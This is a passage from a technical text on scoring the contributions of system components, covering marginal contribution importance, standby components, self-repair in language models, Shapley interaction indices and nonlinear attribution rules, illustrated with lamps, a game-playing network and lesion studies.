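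### Crediting the largest contribution

The rule in the table's last row comes from Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, who designed it for redundant data. Their "components" are features, meaning measurements from which a model predicts something, and $v(S)$ is how well the best possible model can predict from the features in $S$. The score, MCI for short, is

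$$I_i(v) = \max_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Three axioms uniquely determine it when adding a feature never lowers $v$. *Marginal contribution* requires each score to be at least the single-lesion score. *Elimination* requires that removing features never raises the scores of those that remain. *Minimalism* selects the lowest scores that the other two axioms allow.

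The proof takes any set $S$ without $i$ and reduces the system to $S$ and $i$. In this smaller system, $i$ must score at least $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, and by elimination it must score at least as much in the full system. This holds for every $S$, so the score can't be lower than the largest marginal contribution, and minimalism rules out anything higher.

MCI keeps symmetry and gives zero to features that never contribute. It drops efficiency, guaranteeing only that the scores of any group add up to at least what that group achieves alone. It also drops additivity, since the score for a sum of two outcome measures can be lower than the sum of the two scores. In return, it has *duplication invariance*, meaning that adding an exact copy of a feature leaves every existing score unchanged.

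Catav and colleagues show why a scientist might want this. In their example, as with the lamp, the outcome occurs if $f_1$ is true and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ is true. The Shapley values, in units of information, are 0.65 for $f_1$ and 0.15 for each of the others. If three more copies of $f_1$ are added to the data, each of the four copies gets 0.15, while $f_2$ and $f_3$ rise to 0.18 and rank above them. A biologist who measures a mechanism in four ways because they suspect it matters would therefore lower its rank. In another example, one feature predicts the outcome perfectly and the others correlate with it. As the number of correlated features grows, the Shapley value of the perfect predictor falls toward zero, while its MCI stays at 1.

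Whether such a fall is a flaw depends on whether the copies change the thing being studied. Measuring a protein four times has no effect on the disease, but with three spare bulbs in the lamp, no single bulb is indispensable and the two batteries become the weak point. The original bulb's Shapley value drops from 2/3 to 1/12, and each battery's rises from 1/6 to 1/3, which is useful to an engineer deciding what to protect. Catav and colleagues themselves recommend MCI for learning about the world from data, and consider Shapley methods successful at explaining a particular model.

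MCI also discards distinctions that matter for components. In the original lamp, it gives C, which is indispensable, the same score of 1 as each replaceable battery. It can give a harmful component the same score as a useless one. In the simplified game-playing network, the input to neuron 0 either does damage or makes no difference, so its largest contribution is 0.

Finding the largest contribution can require testing every intact set. In an earlier version of the paper, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) note that the problem becomes manageable when marginal contributions never grow as more features join, since each feature then contributes most when it is alone. Otherwise, researchers can sample the sets, but this gives only a lower bound because the sample may miss the best set. Noise in lesion data can also push the estimate up, because the largest of many noisy measurements is likely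 to be too high.

Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, add that MCI underrates correlated features that work in combination and can credit features unrelated to the outcome. Their method removes from the other features whatever information they share with the feature being scored, then measures that feature's contribution once. An experimenter who already knows a component's backups can do something similar by switching them off before measuring the component's contribution.

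### Does a standby component deserve zero?

The dummy axiom gives zero credit only to a component that makes no difference to any set of intact components. Suppose a relay keeps battery B disconnected until battery A fails. In normal use only A powers the lamp, yet this lamp has the same outcome under every combination of lesions as the lamp with both batteries connected. Any rule that uses only $v$ must therefore give each component the same credit in both lamps, and symmetry gives B as much as A. The Shapley value of each battery is 1/6.

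Measurements of the intact system can't always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the two can have the same activity, the same single-lesion effect and the same estimated effect of a small change in their output. The difference appears only when the main component is removed. Experimenters need intact measurements as well as lesions, because lesion outcomes alone can't distinguish a working component from a dormant backup.

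The argument for crediting capacity is that the standby battery keeps the lamp lit if A fails, so removing it as useless would leave the lamp without a backup. A component that is idle in one test may also be active in another.

The case for crediting only actual work is that B does nothing to light the lamp now, just as an unused spare tire does nothing to get a car to its destination. B would be credited for what it would do after a failure that may never happen. In a system with many unused spares, much of the credit could go to parts that have never done anything.

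Researchers can choose whether to credit work or capacity by changing $v$. To credit only work, they switch off A but hold every other component in the state it had in the intact system, so B stays disconnected and the lamp goes out. The outcome is now 1 only if A and C both work, so B is a dummy, and the Shapley values are 1/2 for A, 1/2 for C and 0 for B. If the other components may respond to the lesion, the same four axioms yield credit for capacity instead.

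### Credit for parts the system never uses

Some choices of $v$ give credit to parts that do no work and have no capacity to do any. One such choice, averaging over the data that match the remaining inputs, gave half the credit to an ignored input in Sundararajan and Najmi's example. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how badly this can mislead, using a moving company's model that recommends every male applicant and ignores how well applicants can lift. In the data, 90% of the applicants and all the good lifters are male.

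Suppose the model recommends a man who lifts well. Under this averaging, knowing that he is male raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. Knowing only that he lifts well does the same, because all good lifters are men. Knowing both adds nothing, so the two inputs are duplicates in this $v$ and get 0.05 each. These equal scores don't show that the model selects purely by sex. If the averaging instead draws the missing input from applicants at random, regardless of the known inputs, being male gets 0.10 and lifting gets 0.

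Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their model used only three of ten inputs, but averaging over matching patients also gave credit to the other seven. When they replaced missing inputs with fixed values, those seven got no credit.

The same thing would happen in a lesion study if an experimenter replaced a silenced neuron's output with a prediction from the neurons still working. A neuron that copied another's signal but sent it nowhere could then receive half of the other neuron's credit. With a fixed replacement value, a component that has no path to the output always gets zero credit.

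### Self-repair in language models

Language models are a difficult real case because when one component is removed, later components often make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. A model gives each possible next word a score, its *logit*, and every component adds to or subtracts from that score. Researchers measure self-repair by comparing the removed component's direct contribution to the logit with how much the logit changes after the removal.

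In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as naming the sport an athlete plays. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured the direct contribution of every later layer. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late non-attention layers, which normally lower the favored word's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so practice with missing parts can't explain the effect.

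McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that normally performs the computation is responsible, or the circuit that compensates when that layer is removed. The answer also depends on how the compensation works. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), one component adds 1 to a logit and a later suppressor cancels 70% of that signal. Removing the first component lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the suppressor then has nothing to cancel. The drop would also be 0.3 if a backup supplied 0.7 whenever the first component was missing.

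| Second component | Only the first works | Only the second works | Both work | Shapley value of the first | Shapley value of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Suppressor | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | −0.35 |

The first component has the same single-lesion score and the same Shapley value in both cases, but the second component's credit changes sign. Lesioning the second component shows whether it is a backup or a suppressor, because removing a backup does not change the logit, while removing the suppressor raises it by 0.7.

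Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. Later components compensated for many of the removals, but the amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Part of the compensation came from a rescaling step, in which the model divides its combined signal by a measure of that signal's size before producing its output. Removing a head tends to shrink the signal, so the division amplifies what is left. This offset roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, without any component taking over the head's function.

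There is nonetheless good evidence that GPT-2 small has real backups. When the model has to finish a sentence with the right person's name, three attention heads are largely responsible for its preference for that name. Removing them reduces this preference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

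The method in that paper removes each head twice, once from the intact model and once after the three main heads have been removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. It identifies the backups with a score of 0.941 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.665 for the best method in the main comparison that uses only the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when the researchers first removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups compensate for the three main heads in particular. Rushing and Nanda saw the backups supplying names in other kinds of text, so they aren't idle everywhere.

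Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components that seem to take over after a failure were opposing the failed component all along, and that the failure releases this opposition. In four models that judged statements true or false, they gradually changed the signal of one or two key neurons from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded roughly in a straight line, whereas a component that switches on only after a failure should stay flat at first and then rise. Of those 68, 52 moved against the key neurons. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the pattern, and all seven moved against the signal.

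A straight line shows that the response is gradual, but it doesn't prove that the component is a suppressor. A backup whose contribution starts at zero and grows steadily as the main signal fades would also produce a straight line. Measuring the component's contribution in the intact model distinguishes the two. Ahmad and colleagues found that some of the components they studied opposed the right answer in the intact model and others were inert. The study chose components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of suppressors may differ among other components.

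Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that weaker suppression and backup both contributed to the repair on the same naming task. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from larger contributions by the remaining components, 0.32 from weaker suppression, and the rest from the final rescaling. The 0.51 includes heads that were already retrieving the name, so not all of it came from idle parts.

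Components often oppose each other even without lesions. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and reverses more when that layer writes more. A lesion in such a model removes both a signal and the correction it would have triggered, so the damage may be small even when there is no backup. The GPT-2 family does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the results for GPT-2 small.

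The amount of repair also depends on model size. Gupta and colleagues removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits from six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. Weaker suppression alone offset about 73% of the loss in the smallest model but only about 10% in the largest. The loss measured after removing these heads therefore underestimates their direct contribution far more in the small model than in the large one.

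## Should the effects of components that only work together be split?

A lamp with a single battery lights only if both parts work. Symmetry requires equal shares and efficiency requires them to add up to 1, so each part gets 1/2 even though it achieves nothing alone. Two generators also get 1/2 each, both in a system where each supplies half of a building's power and in a very different one where either can supply all of it.

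| System | Neither works | One works | Both work | Shapley value of each | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and battery | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two half-size generators | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two full-size generators | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |

The joint effect is the effect of the two parts together minus the sum of their separate effects. A positive joint effect means synergy and a negative one means redundancy.

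The case for splitting is that people often have to make decisions about single parts. An engineer choosing which part to protect needs one number for each, and disabling the lamp or its battery gives no reason to favor either. An equal split also matches each part's chance of being the one whose failure puts out the light, if the parts fail in random order.

The case for reporting the joint effect separately is that a researcher can't predict what a lesion will do from equal shares. Removing one part leaves an outcome of 0, 1/2 or 1 in the three systems, even though their shares are identical. A list with 0 for the lamp, 0 for the battery and 1 for the pair describes the first system exactly. A reader can calculate the shares from this list but can't recover the list from the shares. A researcher who wants to know how components work together should therefore report the list as well as the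 shares.

### The Shapley interaction index

In a larger system, the joint effect of two components depends on what else is working. For components $i$ and $j$ and an intact set $S$ that contains neither, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

Guillermo Owen proposed averaging these effects in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended the idea to larger groups in 1999. For a pair, their *Shapley interaction index* is

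$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

The weights are those of the Shapley value for a system in which $i$ and $j$ count as one component. For the lamp C with two batteries, A and B, each pair leaves only one other component, and the cases where it is off and on have equal weight.

| Pair | Joint effect with the third component off | Joint effect with it on | Index |
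|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| A–C | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B–C | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The batteries are redundant, but only when the lamp works. Battery A and the lamp are synergistic, but only when battery B is off.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) sets out the axioms behind the index, which are versions of linearity, symmetry and dummy for groups, and a *recursive axiom*. The recursive axiom defines the interaction between $i$ and $j$ as $i$'s Shapley value when $j is always on minus its value when $j$ is always off. For example, battery A is worth 1/2 if the lamp always works and 0 if it never does, so the interaction between them is 1/2.

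An average can hide interactions that change sign. In a machine that runs on any two of its three parts, two parts have a joint effect of 1 when the third is off and −1 when it is on, so the average for every pair is 0. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that this machine depends entirely on parts working together. The average is correct, but the parts are not independent.

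### Making the interaction scores add up

The Shapley interaction index gives single components their usual Shapley values, which already add up to the whole outcome. Adding the pairs' scores brings the lamp's total to 3/2. Two later indices extend efficiency to groups, so the scores for all groups up to a size the researcher chooses must add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The table reports scores for single components and pairs.

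| Index | A | B | C | A–B | A–C | B–C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley–Taylor index scores a single component by what it achieves alone, which is nothing for the lamp or either battery. For a pair, it averages the joint effect over random orders of switching the components on, given the components that come before both members. The lamp comes before both batteries in a third of the orders, so the batteries score −1/3. The index replaces the recursive axiom with efficiency and an *interaction distribution* axiom. Under the latter, if an outcome requires a whole group, its smaller subgroups get no credit unless they are of the largest size reported.

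Faith-Shap keeps efficiency but replaces interaction distribution with *faithfulness*, which requires that adding up the scores of every group inside $S$ approximate $v(S)$ as closely as possible across all the measured outcomes. The fit is a weighted regression that must be exact for the whole system and the fully ablated one. For the lamp, Faith-Shap's predictions are off by 1/6 for each of the other six outcomes. Shapley–Taylor scores predict the three single-component outcomes exactly but are off by 1/3 for each of the three pairs, which doubles the total squared error.

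Each index gives odd scores in some cases. Tsai and colleagues consider 11 people and a job that needs at least two. A team of two or more earns 1 per member, minus 0.1 for every pair of members because some pairs don't get along. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 that define the game. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody earns anything alone, and each pair +0.1, even though the game subtracts 0.1 for each pair. If the penalty doubles, the full team earns nothing and every Shapley–Taylor score is 0.

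An example adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues favors their index, Shapley–Taylor, over Faith-Shap. Three machines each earn 1 when they run, and there is a bonus of 12 when all three run together. Shapley–Taylor gives each machine 1 and each pair 4. Faith-Shap gives each pair 6 and each machine −1, even though running another machine never reduces earnings.

These problems arise because the indices must include the effects of large groups in the scores for smaller ones. If the researcher allows groups of every size, both indices equal the Harsanyi dividends from the uniqueness proof.

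Even when triples have their own scores, the older Shapley interaction index gives pairs different scores from Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If any input is replaced with a random value, the average output is 1/2, so knowing the other two does not help predict the output. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair 0, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/4 when the model's output is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0. The negative score does not indicate redundancy, because all three inputs are needed in both cases.

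### Scoring a group by the harm of removing it

An experimenter may want to know how much a group matters, rather than how its members interact. Kępczyński and Skibski's Union Shapley value, which gave a group of batteries as much credit as the lamp, answers this question. It averages the harm of removing the whole group from each intact set:

$$U_G(v) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} \frac{(|T|-1)!\,(n-|T|)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T) - v(T \setminus G)\big],$$

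where $T$ runs over the nonempty sets.

Kępczyński and Skibski illustrate the difference with four workers. Workers 1 and 2 together make one product, and workers 3 and 4 together make another. Each worker has a Shapley value of 1/2. Removing workers 1 and 3 stops all production, while removing workers 1 and 2 stops only half.

| Score | Workers 1 and 2 | Workers 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of Shapley values | 1 | 1 |
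| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 0 |
| Union Shapley value | 1/2 | 1 |

The interaction index correctly shows that workers 1 and 3 don't cooperate, but an employer who ranked pairs by it would protect the wrong pair. For any pair, the Union Shapley value is the sum of the members' Shapley values minus a measure of their synergy, so that a joint product isn't counted twice. In the example of the lamp with two batteries, the batteries' synergy measure is −1/3, so the pair scores $1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3$.

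### When a second lesion repairs the first

Fakhar and Hilgetag's network for playing Space Invaders shows what lesioning components in pairs can reveal. A separate network compressed each game screen into six numbers. The playing network received the numbers for two screens, which together showed which way the lasers were moving, and chose one of six actions. Its wiring came from an evolutionary algorithm that started with 12 input and six output neurons, then added, removed and adjusted neurons and connections over many generations of 128 networks.

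Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned every neuron and connection one at a time, with 512 trials of 16 games each. These lesions suggested that two input neurons, −1 and −9, mattered most and that neurons 4 and −5 were harmful. By Shapley value, however, neuron 0 mattered most, and neuron −4, which drives neuron 0, was harmful.

The single-lesion ranking seemed to have some support, because the lesions that hurt the score most also tended to disturb the correlations between neurons' activity the most, while the Shapley values showed no such relationship. Fakhar and Hilgetag think this agreement gives false confidence in a ranking that missed the key parts.

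They looked for interactions between every pair of the 51 connections. They calculated the Shapley value of each pair treated as a single component, then subtracted the value each connection had when the other was cut. This difference equals the Shapley interaction index. The strongest synergy was between neuron 0's connection to itself and the connection from input −4 to neuron 0. A few pairs were strongly redundant, and most interactions were tiny.

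This is the pair of connections behind the freezing player. Cutting the self-connection ruins play, but cutting both connections restores it. The player freezes because neuron 0, which stands for "do nothing", competes with neuron 4, which stands for one of the player's most frequent actions. Input −4 drives neuron 0 and input −1 drives neuron 4, and the two inputs tend to move in opposite directions. Neuron 4 dominates while neuron 0 inhibits itself. Without that inhibition, neuron 0 dominates as input −1 fades. The network would have been simpler without either connection, but evolution added the self-inhibition instead of removing the harmful input.

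Neuroscientists call this a *paradoxical lesion effect*. The best-known case is the Sprague effect, first reported in cats in 1966, in which a second brain lesion restores visual behavior that the first disrupted. One theory is that the second lesion removes inhibition from a competing region. The artificial network's connection strengths stayed fixed throughout the experiments, so such a recovery doesn't require relearning.

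Fakhar and Hilgetag looked for other pairs in which one connection does harm on average when the other is cut but helps when the other is intact. They found many, mostly among the synergistic pairs. The exact number means little, because they sampled 100 orders for the pairs instead of 1,000, and they describe their cutoff for strong interactions as arbitrary.

"Synergy" is also a misleading word for this pair. In the simplified version with only these two connections, the player freezes only when the input works alone. The joint effect is $1 - 1 - 0 + 1 = 1$, the same as for a lamp and its only battery. The lamp and battery produce light together, whereas the self-connection prevents damage that the input would cause. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to look at all four outcomes, not just the joint effect.

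### Interactions inside language models

Aghilar and colleagues measured all 1,024 combinations of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small on a task where the model finishes a sentence with a person's name. The sentence mentions one name twice, and the right answer is the other name. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect the repetition, S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer the model away from the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the other name into the answer.

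For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues recorded the largest positive and largest negative joint effects in any context, instead of an average. The table gives the size of these effects, averaged over the pairs of each kind.

| Heads | Pairs | Largest synergy | Largest redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
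| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The results fit the heads' roles. The two kinds of heads that detect the repetition are redundant, like two batteries. A head that detects it and a head that uses the signal are synergistic, like a battery and a lamp. Name movers are synergistic in some contexts and redundant in others, and these effects would partly cancel out in a single averaged score. However, one unusual combination of lesions can determine the maximum, so it doesn't show how common an interaction is.

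Some heads help only when other heads are active. Switching on one of the name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.05 when the other nine heads were ablated, but raised it by 0.53 when the most favorable combination of those heads was active.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports that removing a set of attention heads and a set of neurons together from AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, had about 24% less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The paper interprets this interaction as redundancy, but the example of a lamp and its only battery suggests the opposite. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, and removing both still lowers it by only 1. By contrast, if two components back each other up, removing either has no effect, but removing both eliminates the output. We'd therefore expect a joint loss smaller than the sum from parts that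 depend on each other, and the Shapley interaction index would count it as synergy in the intact model. The result comes from one measurement that nobody has repeated, and the paper doesn't interpret the smaller interactions it found in other models.

### The cost of a longer list

A system of $n$ components has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. The game player's 51 connections form 1,275 pairs and 20,825 triples. A language model with 1,024 attention heads has about 524,000 pairs and 178 million triples.

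Leaving out the larger groups can distort the scores. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks attention heads for removal by a shortened Shapley value, which splits the dividends of pairs and ignores those of larger groups. For the lamp with two batteries, this formula would give each battery 1/2 and the lamp 1. These scores add up to twice the actual total because the formula omits the dividend of −1 for the group of all three components. The paper also calculates its dividends from the variability of the heads' attention patterns, not from lesions, so they don't measure what the heads contribute to the model's performance.

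Another shortcut is to test interactions only among components that already look important, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did for models with many inputs. This is risky if the components are first selected by single lesions, which give both batteries a score of 0. In the game player, cutting the connection from input −4 to neuron 0 had little effect by itself, so this selection could easily have missed the network's strongest interaction.

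Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, avoid listing every group by assuming that few interactions matter and that large ones usually contain smaller ones that matter too. They studied 96 attention heads at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, as it answered questions on US history. They ran the model with each of 5,000 random sets of heads intact, which took about two and a half hours on one processor, and trained decision trees to predict the model's accuracy from which heads were intact. They could then identify the important interactions from the trees.

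Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers. When Butler and colleagues used the results to decide which heads to keep, the reduced models answered more test questions correctly than models reduced using purely additive scores. This is good evidence that accounting for interactions can improve decisions about components. But the researchers had checked the assumption that large interactions contain smaller ones only for models' inputs, not for attention heads. In their simulations, the method did worse when this assumption was false.

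## Can attributions be added across tasks and measures?

Additivity lets a researcher score components on many small tasks and add up the results. For example, Butler and colleagues scored attention heads using accuracy, which is an average over test questions. Under an additive rule, a head's score for that accuracy is the average of its scores on the individual questions. Similarly, a component's score for the accuracy gap between two groups of people is its score for accuracy on one group minus its score for accuracy on the other.

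Ghorbani and Zou describe a practical case where additivity matters. Several hospitals use the same medical model but cannot share their patients' data. Each hospital can score the model's neurons on its own patients and send only the scores for the researchers to combine. The researchers could do without an additive rule if every hospital tested the same combinations of lesions and reported the model's average accuracy under each. They could then average those accuracies and apply any rule they liked. But each hospital would have to send thousands of numbers for a fixed list of lesions, instead of one number per neuron.

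The additivity axiom covers only sums and averages. Researchers often report a language model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss. Averaging a component's loss scores over many texts gives its score for the average loss, but not for perplexity. Additivity also doesn't determine how to weight tasks. If one task's outcome runs from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 1, the first will dominate an unweighted sum.

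### The same machine on two scales

Suppose component A doubles a machine's output and component B quadruples it.

| Scale | Neither works | Only A | Only B | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Logarithm of output (base 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The same machine's components are synergistic on the first scale and independent on the second. Both rows satisfy all four axioms. An additive rule counts a gain from 1 to 2 as equal to a gain from 7 to 8, which is right if the output is tons of steel for sale. If the researcher cares about percentage changes, a gain from 1 to 2 should count as much as one from 4 to 8, and the logarithm is the better choice.

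Changing the scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose part 1 alone produces 1 and part 2 alone produces 0, but with part 3 working as well they produce 10 and 12. Whatever the other outcomes are, the difference between the Shapley values of parts 1 and 2 is

$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1-0) + (10-12)\big] = -\tfrac12,$$

so part 2 ranks higher. If the researcher scores $\log(1+v)$ instead, using natural logarithms, the difference is

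$$\tfrac12\big[(\log 2 - \log 1) + (\log 11 - \log 13)\big] \approx 0.26,$$

and part 1 ranks higher. The logarithm shrinks the gap between 10 and 12 much more than the gap between 0 and 1. With three parts, the Banzhaf value gives exactly the same two differences.

The reversal is possible only because each part does better in one of the two situations. If one component does at least as well as another whatever else is working, every semivalue ranks it at least as high on every increasing scale. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, study one such case, where the players are training examples and the outcome is an increasing function of a sum with one fixed term per player. They prove that keeping the $k$ examples with the highest Shapley values is then the best choice for every $k$. The machine in the table has this form, so changing the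 scale can alter its shares but not its ranking. Single-lesion rankings never depend on the scale, because they compare only the outcomes with one component missing.

Attributions for language models often measure contributions to either a word's logit or its probability, which differ by more than scale. A component that lowers the logits of competing words makes the right word more probable without changing that word's own logit. It may therefore be a dummy when the measure is the logit but valuable when the measure is the probability. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranks a model's attention heads and neurons by their contributions to logits, and attributes part of a dip in its results to overlooking such components.

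### Different systems with the same scores

A rule that reduces $2^n$ outcomes to $n$ scores must lose information. For example, for any group of two or more components, we can define an outcome that is 1 when exactly one member of the group works, and 0 otherwise. When the components are turned on in random order, the first member of the group adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. Each member is as likely to come first as second, so all the Shapley values are 0. Because the rule is additive, adding any multiple of this outcome to $v$ changes none of the scores. There are $2^n - n - 1$ such groups, which is 4 for three components and over a million for twenty.

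Wang and colleagues give an example with three clients who supply training data. In the first situation, each client's data lets the model answer a different third of the test questions. In the second, clients 1 and 2 have the same data, which covers two thirds of the questions, and client 3's data covers the rest.

| Clients taking part | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
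| First situation | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Second situation | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row adds 1/3 to the first whenever exactly one of clients 1 and 2 takes part, so every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both rows. A buyer who can afford only two clients may choose any pair in the first situation but should avoid the pair 1 and 2 in the second. The buyer can't tell from the Shapley values which situation applies.

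Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, make a similar argument about rankings. They judge a ranking by its *inclusion AUC* (area under the curve): switch on the components from the highest-ranked to the lowest and add up the outcomes after each step,

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} v(\text{top } k \text{ components}).$$

For the lamp with two batteries, switching on C first gives $0 + 1 + 1 = 2$, the best possible total, while switching it on last gives 1.

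For any system of three or more components, their theorem divides the possible orders into at least two classes and shows that a change to $v$ can put the best order in any class without changing any Shapley value. With three components, such a change can put any component in the middle of the best order, even the one with the highest Shapley value.

Li and colleagues also found a four-component case in which the Shapley value gives the best possible ranking for each of two measures, but adding the scores gives the worst possible ranking for the sum of the measures.

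| Measure | Shapley values of components 1 to 4 | Ranking | Its AUC | Best AUC | Worst AUC for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −5, −3.67, −0.33, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 10 | |
| Second | 5.25, 0.42, −2.42, −3.25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 9 | |
| Sum | 0.25, −3.25, −2.75, −1.25 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30 | 0 | −30 |

A random search found this example instantly, so such cases are not rare among arbitrary numbers. They may be much rarer among real systems. In this example, the two measures require opposite orders, and the outcomes rise and fall sharply as components join. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, give the same reply for machine learning, where the data and models that produce the outcomes give them some structure.

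### Scores as an additive approximation

Why would ranking components by their scores ever give a good order? Li and colleagues' answer is that many rules approximate the system by an additive one,

$$v(S) \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} x_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant. In a truly additive system, switching on the components with the largest $x_i$ first is always best. Every semivalue ranks components by the $x_i$ that minimize a weighted sum of squared errors. The Banzhaf value weights all intact sets equally, and its scores are exactly the $x_i$. The Shapley value comes from the fit behind Faith-Shap, with scores for single components only.

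*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) defines component attribution as giving each component a score, where adding the scores should predict the result of ablating any set of components. It notes that there is no obvious reason this should work in a network whose components interact in highly nonlinear ways. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also adds up attention heads' scores, but doesn't assume that the sum equals the effect of changing all those heads together.

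If the scores come from a fit, additivity comes from squaring the errors. Li and colleagues' *p-norm* rules minimize the sum of the absolute errors raised to a power $p$. With $p = 2$ the rule is the Banzhaf value, and with $p = \infty$ it minimizes the largest absolute error. For three or more components, only $p = 2$ gives an additive rule.

An older nonlinear rule, the *least core*, comes from game theory. It divides the whole outcome among the players so that the largest shortfall is as small as possible. A set of players' shortfall is what they could earn alone minus what they receive in total. Often many divisions reach this minimum, and the *egalitarian least core* picks the one whose shares have the smallest sum of squares. For the lamp, the rules compare as follows.

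| Rule | A | B | C | Constant $b$ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Banzhaf value ($p = 2$) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| $p = \infty$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Egalitarian least core | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the four approximations has its largest error, or ties for it, on the lamp without batteries. The Shapley scores predict an outcome of 2/3 there, but the true outcome is 0. The least core assigns the batteries zero credit. A and C can light the lamp without B, so any credit for B would make the combined credit for A and C less than the outcome they can produce together. The same reasoning applies to A. These scores are the same as the single-lesion scores, so the least core is a poor choice for finding backups.

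The egalitarian least core and the p-norm rules with $p$ above 1 all satisfy symmetry and the dummy axiom, and they never give a negative score to a component that never does harm. None of them satisfies additivity, and only the egalitarian least core satisfies efficiency. Young's theorem doesn't use additivity, so it implies that a component's score under the egalitarian least core must sometimes depend on more than its own marginal contributions. The p-norm rule with $p = 1$ fails even the dummy axiom. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, it gives 0 to a component that always adds 1.

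### How the nonlinear rules perform

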